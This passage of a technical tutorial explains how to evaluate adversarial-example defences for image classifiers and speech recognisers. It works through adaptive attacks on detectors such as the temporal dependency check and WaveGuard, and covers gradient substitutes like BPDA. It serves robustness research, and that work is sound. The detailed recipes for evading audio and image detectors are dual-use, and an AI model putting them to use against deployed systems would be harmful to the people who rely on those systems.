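*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a 2019 defence by Hu and colleagues, is harder to express as a loss. It rejects an image if random noise changes the class probabilities too much, which catches inputs near a decision boundary. It also runs its own attack on the image and rejects the image if the attack takes too many steps to change the label, which catches inputs far from a boundary. The step count is computed by a loop and has no useful gradient.

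The designers' adaptive attack summed four loss terms, two of them non-differentiable, with a single weight on the first. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term would dominate and the rest would hardly affect the result. They also noticed that the paper reported a PGD success rate of 8.5% with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the margin loss, although the two usually differ by a few percentage points at most. The designers' version of PGD took steps proportional to the raw gradient instead of using its sign, so it hardly moved with cross-entropy, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident. The defence used the same code to count steps, so the count was a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary.

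Their own attack first runs 100 steps of standard PGD to get an adversarial image $x'$ that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. It then runs a binary search along the straight line between $x'$ and the original $x$, which avoids differentiating either check. If a point withstands noise but needs too many PGD steps to change class, it lies too deep inside the wrong class, and the search moves towards $x$. If it changes class quickly but fails the noise check, the search moves back towards $x'$. If it fails both checks, the attack starts again from a new $x'$. An earlier version tried 1,000 points along the line. It took several minutes per image, because the detector runs PGD for every point, and it sometimes missed a very narrow range that would have worked. Binary search fixed both problems. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector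 caught none of the adversarial images.

### Starting with the simplest loss

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting as close as possible to plain gradient descent with a suitable loss, and adding a component only after the simpler attack has failed, because failures of simple attacks are easier to diagnose. If an attack with one term fails, the evaluator can check the few possible causes, whereas an attack with four terms may fail because of a badly chosen weight, a conflict between gradients, a bad approximation or a programming error, and the failure looks the same as robustness.

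An attacker can often build a simple loss from the defence's decision rule, which may be much simpler than its training. One of the thirteen defences has an unusual training loss and a good deal of theory, but it classifies an image by picking the class whose fixed centre $\mu_i$ is nearest to the image's features. Standard attacks turned these distances into probabilities and maximised cross-entropy, which left the model with 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Minimising the distance to each wrong centre in turn reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

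The generative classifier looked much harder to attack because it has three networks, four terms in each class score, random sampling and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one, a cross-entropy term for the label, differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, averaging over more random samples than the defence uses, and reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack ignored the detector, yet the detector caught only 20% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. To evade the detector on MNIST as well, they made the sampling deterministic so that the classifier's noise would not hide the result. They then ran the same attack, checked the detector after every step, and stopped at the first image that passed. This succeeded on every image without a detector term in the loss.

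## Attacking a detector that reads the decoded text

A detector can work from a speech recogniser's output text alone. Its score then has no useful gradient, and some designers have treated this as protection in itself. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-documented detector of this kind and concluded that it resisted adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it two years later. They worked out which transcripts would satisfy the detector and used the ordinary CTC loss to produce them, so they didn't need to differentiate the detector or approximate its gradient.

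### The temporal dependency detector

The detector relies on the fact that, when a recording of ordinary speech is cut in half, the transcript of the first half should match the beginning of the full transcript, apart from a possible error near the cut. An attacker usually tunes a perturbation on the whole recording, so the perturbation may stop working when the recording is cut.

The detector first transcribes an initial portion $k$ of the recording, for example half. It then transcribes the whole recording and truncates the result to the same number of characters as the first transcript. It rejects the recording if the two strings differ by more than a threshold. Yang and colleagues measured the difference by character error rate, by word error rate (the same calculation with words in place of characters), and by the length of the strings' shared prefix. Because the two strings have the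 same number of characters, the character error rate is the same whichever string's length it is divided by.

One example is a recording of the sentence "then good bye said the rats and they went home". The first half alone is transcribed as "then good bye said the raps", with one wrong word out of six. After a static attack, the full recording is transcribed as "this is an adversarial example", but its first half gives "thes on adequate", with no word right.

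The detector was tested on DeepSpeech with 50 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and 50 from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings. Carlini and Wagner's static attack generated the adversarial examples. With half the recording as the prefix and word error rate as the measure, the AUC was 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. Character error rate gave similar values, 0.933 and 0.916, while using the shared prefix as the measure gave lower ones, 0.806 and 0.859. A small neural network trained to separate adversarial from harmless recordings reached only 0.645 and 0.712. The choice of prefix mattered little against this attack, and the best AUC was 0.969, with four fifths of the recording as the prefix and character error rate as the measure.

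### The designers' adaptive attacks

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break three audio transformations, succeeding against each at least 90% of the time. They expected the temporal dependency detector to be harder to break, because even an attacker who knows $k$ can't differentiate the comparison. They tried three attacks that don't require differentiating it.

The segment attack perturbs only the first part of the recording. It succeeded on 2% of the 50 recordings from each dataset. In one failure, the original ended in "lost in reveriey" and the target was "this is an adversarial example", but the recogniser returned "this is an adversarial losin ver". The perturbation had replaced the words in the first part, but the unperturbed part still produced a garbled version of the original ending.

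The concatenation attack perturbs the two parts separately and then joins them. One version optimises the first part to be transcribed as the beginning of the target and the second as the remainder. The other optimises the first part to be transcribed as the whole target and the second as silence. Both versions failed. In the first version, the separate parts were transcribed as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording was transcribed as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift". DeepSpeech is a bidirectional recurrent network, so its output for one frame depends on the audio before and after that frame. Joining the parts changes that context, and neither optimisation ran the recogniser on the joined recording.

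Yang and colleagues took this failure as evidence that temporal dependency is hard to fake. It is better evidence that a perturbation has to be optimised in every context where the detector will use it, which their third attack does. The combination attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x+\delta,\, t) + \ell((x+\delta)_k,\, t_k)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the CTC loss, $(x+\delta)_k$ is the first portion $k$ of the perturbed recording and $t_k$ is the corresponding part of the target. The attacker may include several prefixes at once. The table gives the detector's AUC, using word error rate, for different choices by the attacker and the detector. A lower value is better for the attacker.

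| Prefixes in the attack | Detector uses 1/2 | Detector uses 2/3 | Detector uses 3/4 | Detector draws from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| drawn from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

In Yang and colleagues' own tests of their detector, an attacker who knew the one prefix in use brought it close to chance. The AUC was 0.518 when the prefix was half the recording and the detector used character error rate. Their claim of robustness rested on the version that draws the prefix length at random, which they wrote appeared robust in all cases.

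The table supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. Every fixed set of prefixes in the attack covers only lengths of one half or more, but half of the detector's random draws are shorter, and the attacker did nothing to make those consistent. Even so, as the attacker added prefixes, the random detector's AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.734. The attack also got worse at the prefixes it already covered as more were added, which suggests that the optimiser could not easily meet all the conditions at once.

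### Why the attack needs no gradient from the detector

The detector computes its score in five operations. Cutting the audio is differentiable, since it copies the first samples and drops the rest, and so is the network. Decoding, truncating the full transcript and computing the edit distance are not. Decoding picks one string from many, so a tiny change in the waveform usually leaves the transcript unchanged. Truncation uses a whole number of characters, which also comes from a decoded string, and the edit distance is a whole number too. The score is therefore constant almost everywhere and jumps at isolated points. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, even when a slightly larger step would change a letter.

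The attacker can get round this because the desired outcome is known in advance. Write $C$ for the recogniser with its decoder, $x'_k$ for the first portion of the adversarial recording, and $l$ for the number of characters in $C(x'_k)$. Suppose that

$$C(x') = t \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(x'_k) = t_{1..l},$$

where $t_{1..l}$ is the first $l$ characters of the target. The detector takes the first $l$ characters of the full transcript, which is $t_{1..l}$, and compares them with the transcript of the prefix, which is also $t_{1..l}$. The edit distance is zero. The word error rate is zero too, and the shared prefix is as long as it can be, so the attacker doesn't even need to know which of the three measures the defender uses.

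Both conditions ask a recogniser to output a given text, which is what the CTC loss measures. The surrogate loss is therefore

$$L(x') = \text{CTC}(x', t) + \text{CTC}(x'_k,\, t_{1..l}).$$

The two losses can simply be added, because a CTC loss is never negative and so one term cannot cancel a high value of the other. If the sum $L$ is below $\ln 2$, so is each term, and an exact decoder returns both texts, which fools the recogniser and evades the detector. Real decoders are approximate, so the attack still runs the decoder on each candidate and compares the strings.

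The converse fails for several reasons. A text can be the most probable one even if its probability is far below one half. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an original recording to an adversarial one, the target phrase did not appear until the CTC loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the decoder may return the target long before the loss gets near $\ln 2$. The surrogate also requires an exact match, spaces included, while the detector's code ignores spaces and the detector allows some disagreement, since harmless recordings often have a wrong letter near the cut.

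Optimising the surrogate can also miss some solutions. If the prefix decodes to nothing, both strings are empty and agree trivially, unless the defender treats an empty transcript as suspicious. An attacker could then try to silence the first part of the recording and put the whole target into the rest. Carlini and Wagner found silence easier to produce than any chosen phrase, with a distortion below −45 dB. But fitting text into less time requires more distortion, and their mean rose to −18 dB at the maximum of 50 characters per second.

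As with logit matching, a failure to minimise such a strict loss proves little about the detector, but any success is a real one.

The same derivation works for other defences that compare texts. The attacker chooses a set of transcripts that would satisfy the comparison and adds one CTC term for each. For WaveGuard, both transcripts get the same target, although the attacker may also need a gradient for its audio transformation. Tramèr and colleagues leave readers to consider a variant in which the detector transcribes the left and right halves separately and checks that the two texts, joined, equal the full transcript. Attacking this detector takes three terms: the whole target for the whole recording, its first $l$ characters for the left half, and the remaining characters for the right half. The failed concatenation attack had only the last two terms.

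### Which text the prefix should aim for

Suppose the target is "browse to evil dot com" and the prefix currently decodes to 10 characters of something else. Then $l = 10$, and the prefix's target is "browse to ", including the final space. If the prefix decodes to 12 characters a few steps later, its target becomes "browse to ev". If the recogniser drops the final space and returns the nine characters "browse to", then $l$ becomes 9 and the strings still match.

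The attacker therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which letters belong before the cut. Under a fixed rule, such as half the target's characters for half the audio, the audio before the cut would have to decode to "browse to e" whatever the timing of the original speech. When $l$ follows the current transcript instead, any split is acceptable if the two transcripts agree on it. However, the loss jumps whenever $l$ changes, so its values at consecutive steps aren't always comparable.

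The attacker can optimise the prefix towards the beginning of $t$ from the first step, because the full recording will decode to $t$ if the attack succeeds. Both terms of the loss then push the shared audio towards the same words. Tramèr and colleagues warn against copying the detector literally, which would mean optimising the prefix towards the first $l$ characters of whatever the full recording currently decodes to. Early in the search, the full recording still decodes to something close to the original sentence. If that is "the weather is fine" and $l = 10$, the prefix's target would be "the weathe". One term would then push the samples in the first half of the audio towards the original words while the other pushed the same samples away from them. The prefix's target would also change every time the full transcript did.

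### The Carlini-Wagner audio attack

The surrogate still needs an optimiser, and Tramèr and colleagues built on the audio attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2018. Like their image attack, it looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Gradient descent on the peak level itself tends to oscillate around a solution without settling. The attack therefore minimises the squared L2 norm and holds the peak under a separate bound $\tau$:

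$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\text{CTC}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording.

The attack starts with a large bound $\tau$, which makes a first success easy. At each step it computes the gradient through the network and the frequency preprocessing, back to the audio samples, and updates all the samples together. It uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each sample, with a learning rate of 10 on the 16-bit scale and at most 5,000 steps. Once the decoder returns exactly the target phrase, the attack lowers $\tau$ and continues from the current perturbation. It repeats this until it can't find a solution under the tighter bound, then returns the last successful perturbation.

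The attack requires many small steps. Carlini and Wagner found that a single large step along the sign of the gradient, which often fools image classifiers, reduced the CTC loss at first but soon stopped helping. They attribute this to the strong non-linearity of the preprocessing and the recurrent network. Generating one adversarial recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when they ran ten together. Each additional character in the target required a perturbation roughly 0.1 dB louder.

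Tramèr and colleagues describe the default code as lowering the bound by 10% after each success. Each reduction is about 0.9 dB, so seven successes more than halve the permitted peak.

### Attacking three prefixes at once

Tramèr and colleagues chose the hardest version of the detector, which draws $k$ uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 for each recording. They required success at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 simultaneously, which amounts to minimising

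$$\text{CTC}(x', t) + \sum_{k \in \{0.25,\, 0.5,\, 0.75\}} \text{CTC}(x'_k,\, t_{1..l_k}).$$

If the three prefixes currently decode to 5, 10 and 17 characters, their targets are "brows", "browse to " and "browse to evil do". Each step runs the recogniser on the full recording and on each prefix, and uses all four gradients to update one perturbation. The first quarter of the audio appears in all four runs, so its samples have to work in four contexts, while the last quarter appears only in the full recording. The attack lowered the distortion bound only when the full transcript equalled the target and the prefix transcripts exactly matched the start of it.

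This objective does not guarantee success at other prefix lengths. A cut at 0.6 gives the network a context that was not used during the attack, and the last few letters before the cut may change. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a perturbation made for 1/2 and 2/3 was still easy to detect at 3/4. Tramèr and colleagues hoped that three prefixes would cover the lengths in between, and report that they did in practice. About a sixth of the detector's range, from 0.2 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.8, lies outside the span of the three prefixes. The evidence that the attack works across the whole range is its measured success, not a proof. The theory of averaging over such configurations explains when a few samples are likely to be enough.

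The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. Because the attack had no fixed distortion bound, its success rate is not very informative on its own, so Tramèr and colleagues also compared how much distortion it needed. The median L-infinity distortion was 46 with the detector and 41 without it, on a 16-bit scale with 65,536 values. This is a ratio of 1.12, or about 1 dB. They judge this increase no better than what simple baseline defences, such as rounding the samples, achieve.

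An increase of this size is close to one step of the shrinking schedule. If the runs kept the default reduction of 10%, a bound of 46 would next become 41.4. A median over many recordings can show differences smaller than one step, but the exact figure deserves little weight. It probably overstates how much the detector hinders an attacker, since the attack required exact agreement at three prefix lengths, while the detector checks only one and allows some tolerance.

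Exact agreement also makes adversarial recordings more consistent than harmless speech, which often scores above zero, as "rats" and "raps" did. A successful adversarial recording scores zero at every prefix it matches. If most of the detector's random cuts produce such a match, its AUC would fall below 0.5, and changing the threshold couldn't help.

Later papers test new attacks against the detector. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), on protecting speech from automatic transcription, includes it among its countermeasures.

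Some attacks evade the detector without being designed to. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) builds its recordings on several recognisers so that they transfer to unknown ones, and all of its attacks succeeded with the detector's $k$ at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) removed faint components of the speech to cause transcription errors of any kind, and found that the detector did no better than random guessing. This is probably because the damage is local, so the transcripts of the prefix and the full recording contain the same errors.

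### An attack that should not have failed

In the original evaluation, the combination attack penalised large perturbations but set no upper limit on them, and it still failed on some recordings. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the evaluation, because an attacker with no limit should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original audio.

Some perturbation always produces the target transcription and passes the detector. The attacker could take a clean recording of someone saying the target phrase and let $\delta$ be the difference between that recording and the original. The sum $x+\delta$ is then ordinary speech, which the recogniser transcribes as the target and the detector accepts as readily as any other harmless recording. This perturbation is enormous, but the attack's rules allow it. Failing to find a solution therefore suggests a problem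 with the loss or the optimiser and is not evidence that the detector is robust.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected two causes. One was that the combination attack multiplies both CTC terms by the same constant, when they expected each to need its own weight. They began with equal weights anyway, planning to add a second constant only if the simple version failed. It didn't fail, so equal weights are not an obstacle in themselves.

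Tramèr and colleagues also suspected an error in the attack code. The original audio attack is complicated and hard to debug, and there are several ways to mishandle its shrinking bound. For example, the unmodified attack tightens the bound as soon as the recogniser outputs the target. If an adaptive version kept that rule, it would keep tightening the bound around recordings that the detector still rejects. Another plausible mistake would be to aim the prefix at the current full transcript. Yang and colleagues released the code for their defence but not for this attack, so Tramèr and colleagues couldn't confirm any explanation. They did show that nearly the same objective, implemented differently, succeeded every time.

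A similar sign appears in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), which attacks the recognition of live speech. It uses a language model to predict a speaker's next words and generate a disruptive perturbation before the speaker says them. The attack raised Wav2Vec 2.0's word error rate from about 2% to as much as 35.6%. Whenever the perturbation began without delay, the attack also beat a PGD attack that had access to the complete recording. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the language model's predictions. But if both attacks could alter the same stretch of audio under the same noise limit, PGD could also have produced the perturbation that beat it. Its lower score suggests that it stopped early or optimised a loss that tracks word errors poorly, so it is a doubtful upper limit for what an attacker can do.

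### Models that generate text token by token

The CTC loss suits recognisers that output a distribution over characters for every frame. Wav2Vec 2.0 can be trained this way, and Xie and colleagues still use the CTC loss against it. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, instead uses an encoder to turn the audio into features and a decoder to generate the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the audio and the tokens before it, and generation stops when the decoder produces a special end-of-text token. Whisper doesn't output frame-by-frame characters to align, so CTC's sum over alignments doesn't apply.

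The natural replacement is cross-entropy on the target's tokens:

$$\text{CE}(x', t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \log P(t_i \mid x',\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $t_{n+1}$ is the end-of-text token. The attacker feeds the decoder the correct earlier tokens of the target, whatever it would have generated itself, and asks how probable the next one is. Every term is differentiable with respect to the audio.

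A low loss is easier to prove sufficient here than for CTC. If the total loss is below $\ln 2$, the product of the target tokens' probabilities is above one half, so each probability is too. Each target token is then the most likely choice at its position, and a greedy decoder that starts correctly follows the target to the end. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 multiply to 0.648, a loss of 0.43. A CTC loss this low does not guarantee that greedy decoding produces the target. Beam search may rescale scores by length, so the evaluator should still run the real decoder.

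Attackers were replacing the CTC loss with cross-entropy before Whisper existed. Qin, Carlini and colleagues did so in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) to attack Lingvo, a recogniser whose decoder, like Whisper's, generates text in sequence. They kept the shrinking bound, then used a second stage to hide the perturbation beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies. Their attack succeeded on every full-sentence target. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) combines the two losses to attack a recogniser with both CTC and attention outputs.

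Whisper needed a further adjustment. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the standard Carlini-Wagner attack had trouble with it and traced the problem to the first token, which was especially hard to change. They gave that token extra weight:

$$\frac{1}{L+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{L} \mathcal{L}_i\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the cross-entropy for token $i$ and $L$ is the number of tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the value they used, the first of five tokens gets a weight of one third and each of the others one sixth. An error at the start is costly because the decoder bases everything that follows on it, while the loss assumes that the earlier tokens are right.

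The rest of the procedure resembles the 2018 attack. It starts with a loose L-infinity bound, checks the transcript at every step, and multiplies the bound by 0.7 after each success, up to eight times in 2,000 steps. The table shows how often Whisper returned exactly the target sentence, "OK Google, browse to evil.com", with the average signal-to-noise ratio in brackets. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation.

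| Model size | English-only | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 94.1% (41.3 dB) | 82.3% (36.6 dB) |
| Base | 100% (38.7 dB) | 76.5% (35.1 dB) |
| Small | 82.4% (40.0 dB) | 52.9% (32.0 dB) |
| Medium | 76.5% (40.5 dB) | 64.7% (29.5 dB) |
| Large | none | 82.4% (26.6 dB) |

These percentages come from 17 recordings, so each recording accounts for about 6 points and most differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance. Olivier and Raj also say they counted only successes above 30 dB, which doesn't fit the averages for the two largest multilingual models. They suggest that multilingual training may make targeted attacks harder. The attack's limited number of steps could also explain some of the failures, since it starts with a loose bound, at a ratio of about 15 dB.

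To attack a temporal dependency detector in front of Whisper, an evaluator would add a second cross-entropy term for the prefix:

$$\text{CE}(x', t) + \text{CE}(x'_k,\, t_{1..l}).$$

The detector cuts the transcript by characters and may cut inside a token, so the evaluator has to retokenise the shortened text instead of taking the first few tokens of the target. The prefix term also has to include the end-of-text token. Without it, the decoder could produce "browse to " and continue with other words, which would change $l$ and might break the match. Olivier and Raj tested only the single-term attack, so it is not known how much distortion the second term would add on Whisper.

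The end-of-text token can be an effective target. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, trained one short sound that makes Whisper produce this token immediately when placed before a recording. The loss is the negative log-probability of the end-of-text token in first position, averaged over many recordings. On the two small English-only models they tested, a 0.64-second sound produced an empty transcript in 93% and 94% of cases. An attacker who only wants to suppress a transcript might not need a second loss term against this detector, because the transcript of a prefix containing the sound would usually be empty too and so match the full transcript.

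Adversarial recordings made for one kind of recogniser are a poor substitute for attacking another kind with a loss written for it. Wong and Shen trained a sound on one Whisper model, and it had almost no effect on a second that differed only in size. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports better transfer with a different method, which alters speech features and resynthesises the audio, but describes transfer from Whisper to CTC models as harder because their encoders and decoding objectives differ. If an evaluator tests a Whisper-based detector with recordings made for DeepSpeech, most of them may fail to fool Whisper, leaving no attack for the detector to catch.

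## Getting gradients through a non-differentiable transformation

The attack on the temporal dependency detector avoided the decoder because its loss used the network's output before decoding. A transformation that comes before the network is harder to avoid. If a defence rounds the colours of an image, or compresses and rebuilds a recording, the gradient must pass through that step to reach the input the attacker controls. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a typical JPEG or MP3 encoder provides no gradient.

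Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA for such steps. Let $g$ be the transformation, $f$ the classifier and $h$ a differentiable stand-in that resembles $g$. The attack runs the real $g$ forward and computes the gradient of the loss at $g(x)$. It then uses the derivative of $h$ to carry that gradient back to $x$:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(f(g(x))) \;\approx\; J_h(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z\, \ell(f(z))\big|_{z=g(x)},$$

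where $J_h(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. The simplest stand-in is the identity, $h(x) = x$. The attack then computes the gradient at the transformed input and applies it unchanged to the original one.

Suppose a defence rounds a single pixel to the nearest quarter, and the classifier makes the error the attacker wants when the rounded value $z$ is above 0.35. The loss is $0.35 - z$, which has a slope of −1 and turns negative when the attack succeeds. The pixel starts at 0.30 and moves by 0.03 per step. The true gradient of the defended loss is zero at 0.30, because 0.30 and 0.31 both round to 0.25. Replacing the rounding with the identity in the backward pass gives a gradient of −1, so the attack raises the pixel.

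| Step | Pixel | Rounded value | Loss with rounding | Loss without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

The defended loss stays at 0.10 for two steps and drops once the pixel passes 0.375. An evaluator who gave up after two steps without progress would miss the successful attack. The last column shows why the real transformation has to stay in the forward pass. An attack that left out rounding would stop at 0.36, where the undefended classifier errs but the defended one still receives 0.25. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. They also warn that BPDA often needs more iterations than ordinary gradient descent, because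 each step is only roughly in the right direction.

### Choosing a stand-in

The identity is the natural first choice because it takes almost no work to implement. Athalye and colleagues used it against the image transformations of Guo and colleagues, and it was enough on its own for reduced colour depth and JPEG compression. Total variance minimisation and quilting also involve randomness, so for these they averaged the approximate gradient over random draws. Every targeted attack on ImageNet succeeded, and the strongest defence fell from over 60% accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget its designers had considered. Quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

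Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, including this one. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that are missing, random or numerically unusable. They broke six of these defences completely and one partially. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers had dismissed an end-to-end attack because the gradient through the model vanishes and takes too much computation. BPDA doesn't need that gradient, and it reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

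The identity only works if the output resembles the input value by value. Looking or sounding the same is not enough. For example, the transformation $g(x) = -x$ flips the sign of every audio sample. The recording sounds the same, but raising an input sample now lowers the corresponding output sample. The identity therefore gives the opposite of the correct direction, and every step makes the attack worse. Realistic transformations are less extreme, but rebuilding a waveform from a summary of its frequencies can shift their phases, which reverses the gradient at some frequencies.

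*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how several image transformations change clean inputs. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, whereas diffusion models change the image more. According to the paper, this is why BPDA with the identity works well against filters and compression but much less well against diffusion models.

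If the identity fails, the attacker can write a differentiable version of the transformation by hand. Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value $x$ with a string of bits. With ten levels, bit $k$ is 1 if $x$ exceeds $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The identity can't replace this encoding because the output has ten values per input value. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced bit $k$ with $\max(x - k/10,\, 0)$ in the backward pass. For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these values up gives the real encoding, and each of the six positive values has a slope of 1.

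At a bound of 0.031, the encoded CIFAR-10 model had 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack and 0% under this attack. A second version combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak attack the designers used to generate the training examples.

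A hand-written version can still fail if it leaves out the part of the transformation that matters, or if the transformation runs so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. For long computations, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variables. If $g$ leaves every output of some differentiable function $m(z)$ unchanged, the attacker can set $x' = m(z)$ and search over $z$ without differentiating $g$. This suits Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative model, because the attacker can search among the images that the model generates. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among these images, which would defeat a perfect version of the defence. The actual defence searches imprecisely and altered these examples, so they used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of the images and was their only partial break.

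When the transformation is too complicated to rewrite, or the attacker can only run it, a trained network can serve as $h$. The attacker collects input-output pairs and trains the network to reproduce the outputs. But two functions can have similar outputs and very different slopes, and a network that learns the average output of a random transformation may miss the variation that the attack has to survive. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that this approach failed against a diffusion purifier, apparently because the trained network could not capture how much the purifier's output varied for the same image. The attack succeeded against a weaker, nine-step purifier, where computing the gradient through the entire defence was practical. It reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 iterations, but took two days on two data-centre graphics cards.

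The last resort is to treat the entire defence as a black box. If it returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trying small changes:

$$\nabla L(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{L(x+\sigma u) - L(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\, u\right],$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $\sigma$ is the size of the trial change. In the rounding example, $\sigma = 0.01$ gives zero, because 0.29 and 0.31 round to the same value. With $\sigma = 0.10$, the trial values of 0.20 and 0.40 round to 0.25 and 0.50, and the estimate is $(-0.15 - 0.10)/0.20 = -1.25$. This has the right sign, although the true gradient is zero. The choice of $\sigma$ therefore matters, and so does the number of trials. Testing every sample of a one-second recording separately takes 32,000 runs of the recogniser for a single step. Random directions need fewer runs but give a noisier estimate, and any randomness in the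 defence adds more noise.

An attacker who learns only the final decision can start from an input that already succeeds, such as a clean recording of the target phrase, and move it towards the original while the decision stays favourable. Tramèr and colleagues' binary search between an adversarial image and its original worked this way. Decision-based attacks don't need a useful score, but each run provides very little information, so they can easily run out of time before the distortion is small. The failure of an attack without gradients is weak evidence of robustness, but if it succeeds where a gradient attack failed, the gradients were probably at fault.

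### WaveGuard's adaptive evaluation

WaveGuard shows how much the choice of stand-in can affect a result. To make the transcripts before and after the transformation both match the target $t$, Hussain and colleagues minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\text{CTC}(x+\delta,\, t) + c_2\,\text{CTC}(g(x+\delta),\, t) \quad\text{such that}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

They set $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ because the two CTC losses had similar sizes, and left out the L2 penalty by setting $c$ to zero. Each attack ran for 5,000 iterations with a learning rate of 10 and used only the sign of the gradient. Whenever both transcripts exactly matched the target, the attack multiplied the maximum permitted perturbation size by 0.8. If this never happened, it returned the last perturbation. The tests used DeepSpeech and 100 recordings from Common Voice.

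The identity approximation was enough to break two of the five transformations with little distortion: quantisation, which stores each sample with 6 bits, and filtering, which weakens very low and very high frequencies. It led to high distortion on resampling, which reduces the number of samples per second from 16,000 to 6,000 and interpolates the missing samples, so Hussain and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of that transformation.

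Approximating the transformation with the identity did not work at all for mel inversion or linear predictive coding (LPC). Mel inversion reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy over time in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch. This discards the phase, the position of each wave in its cycle, so the transformation has to estimate a phase to rebuild the waveform. LPC models speech as a source of sound passing through a filter that represents the vocal tract. For each 25-millisecond window, it predicts every sample from a weighted sum of the previous 20, then uses the weights as the filter and passes random noise through it to produce new speech. Both transformations preserve the words but change the individual samples, so the identity is a poor approximation of either.

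Hussain and colleagues therefore wrote differentiable versions of these two as well, and used them only in the backward pass. They also fixed the random noise in LPC so that the attack and the defence used the same noise, which means the LPC results apply to an attacker who knows the noise in advance. The table gives the results on a 16-bit scale. The last column shows how often the transformed recording produced exactly the target phrase.

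| Transformation | Initial bound | Mean distortion | Detector's AUC | Target after transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 0.45 | 72% |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | 0.11 | 81% |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | 0.31 | 78% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 0.97 | 0% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0% |
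| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 0.48 | 31% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 0.21 | 73% |

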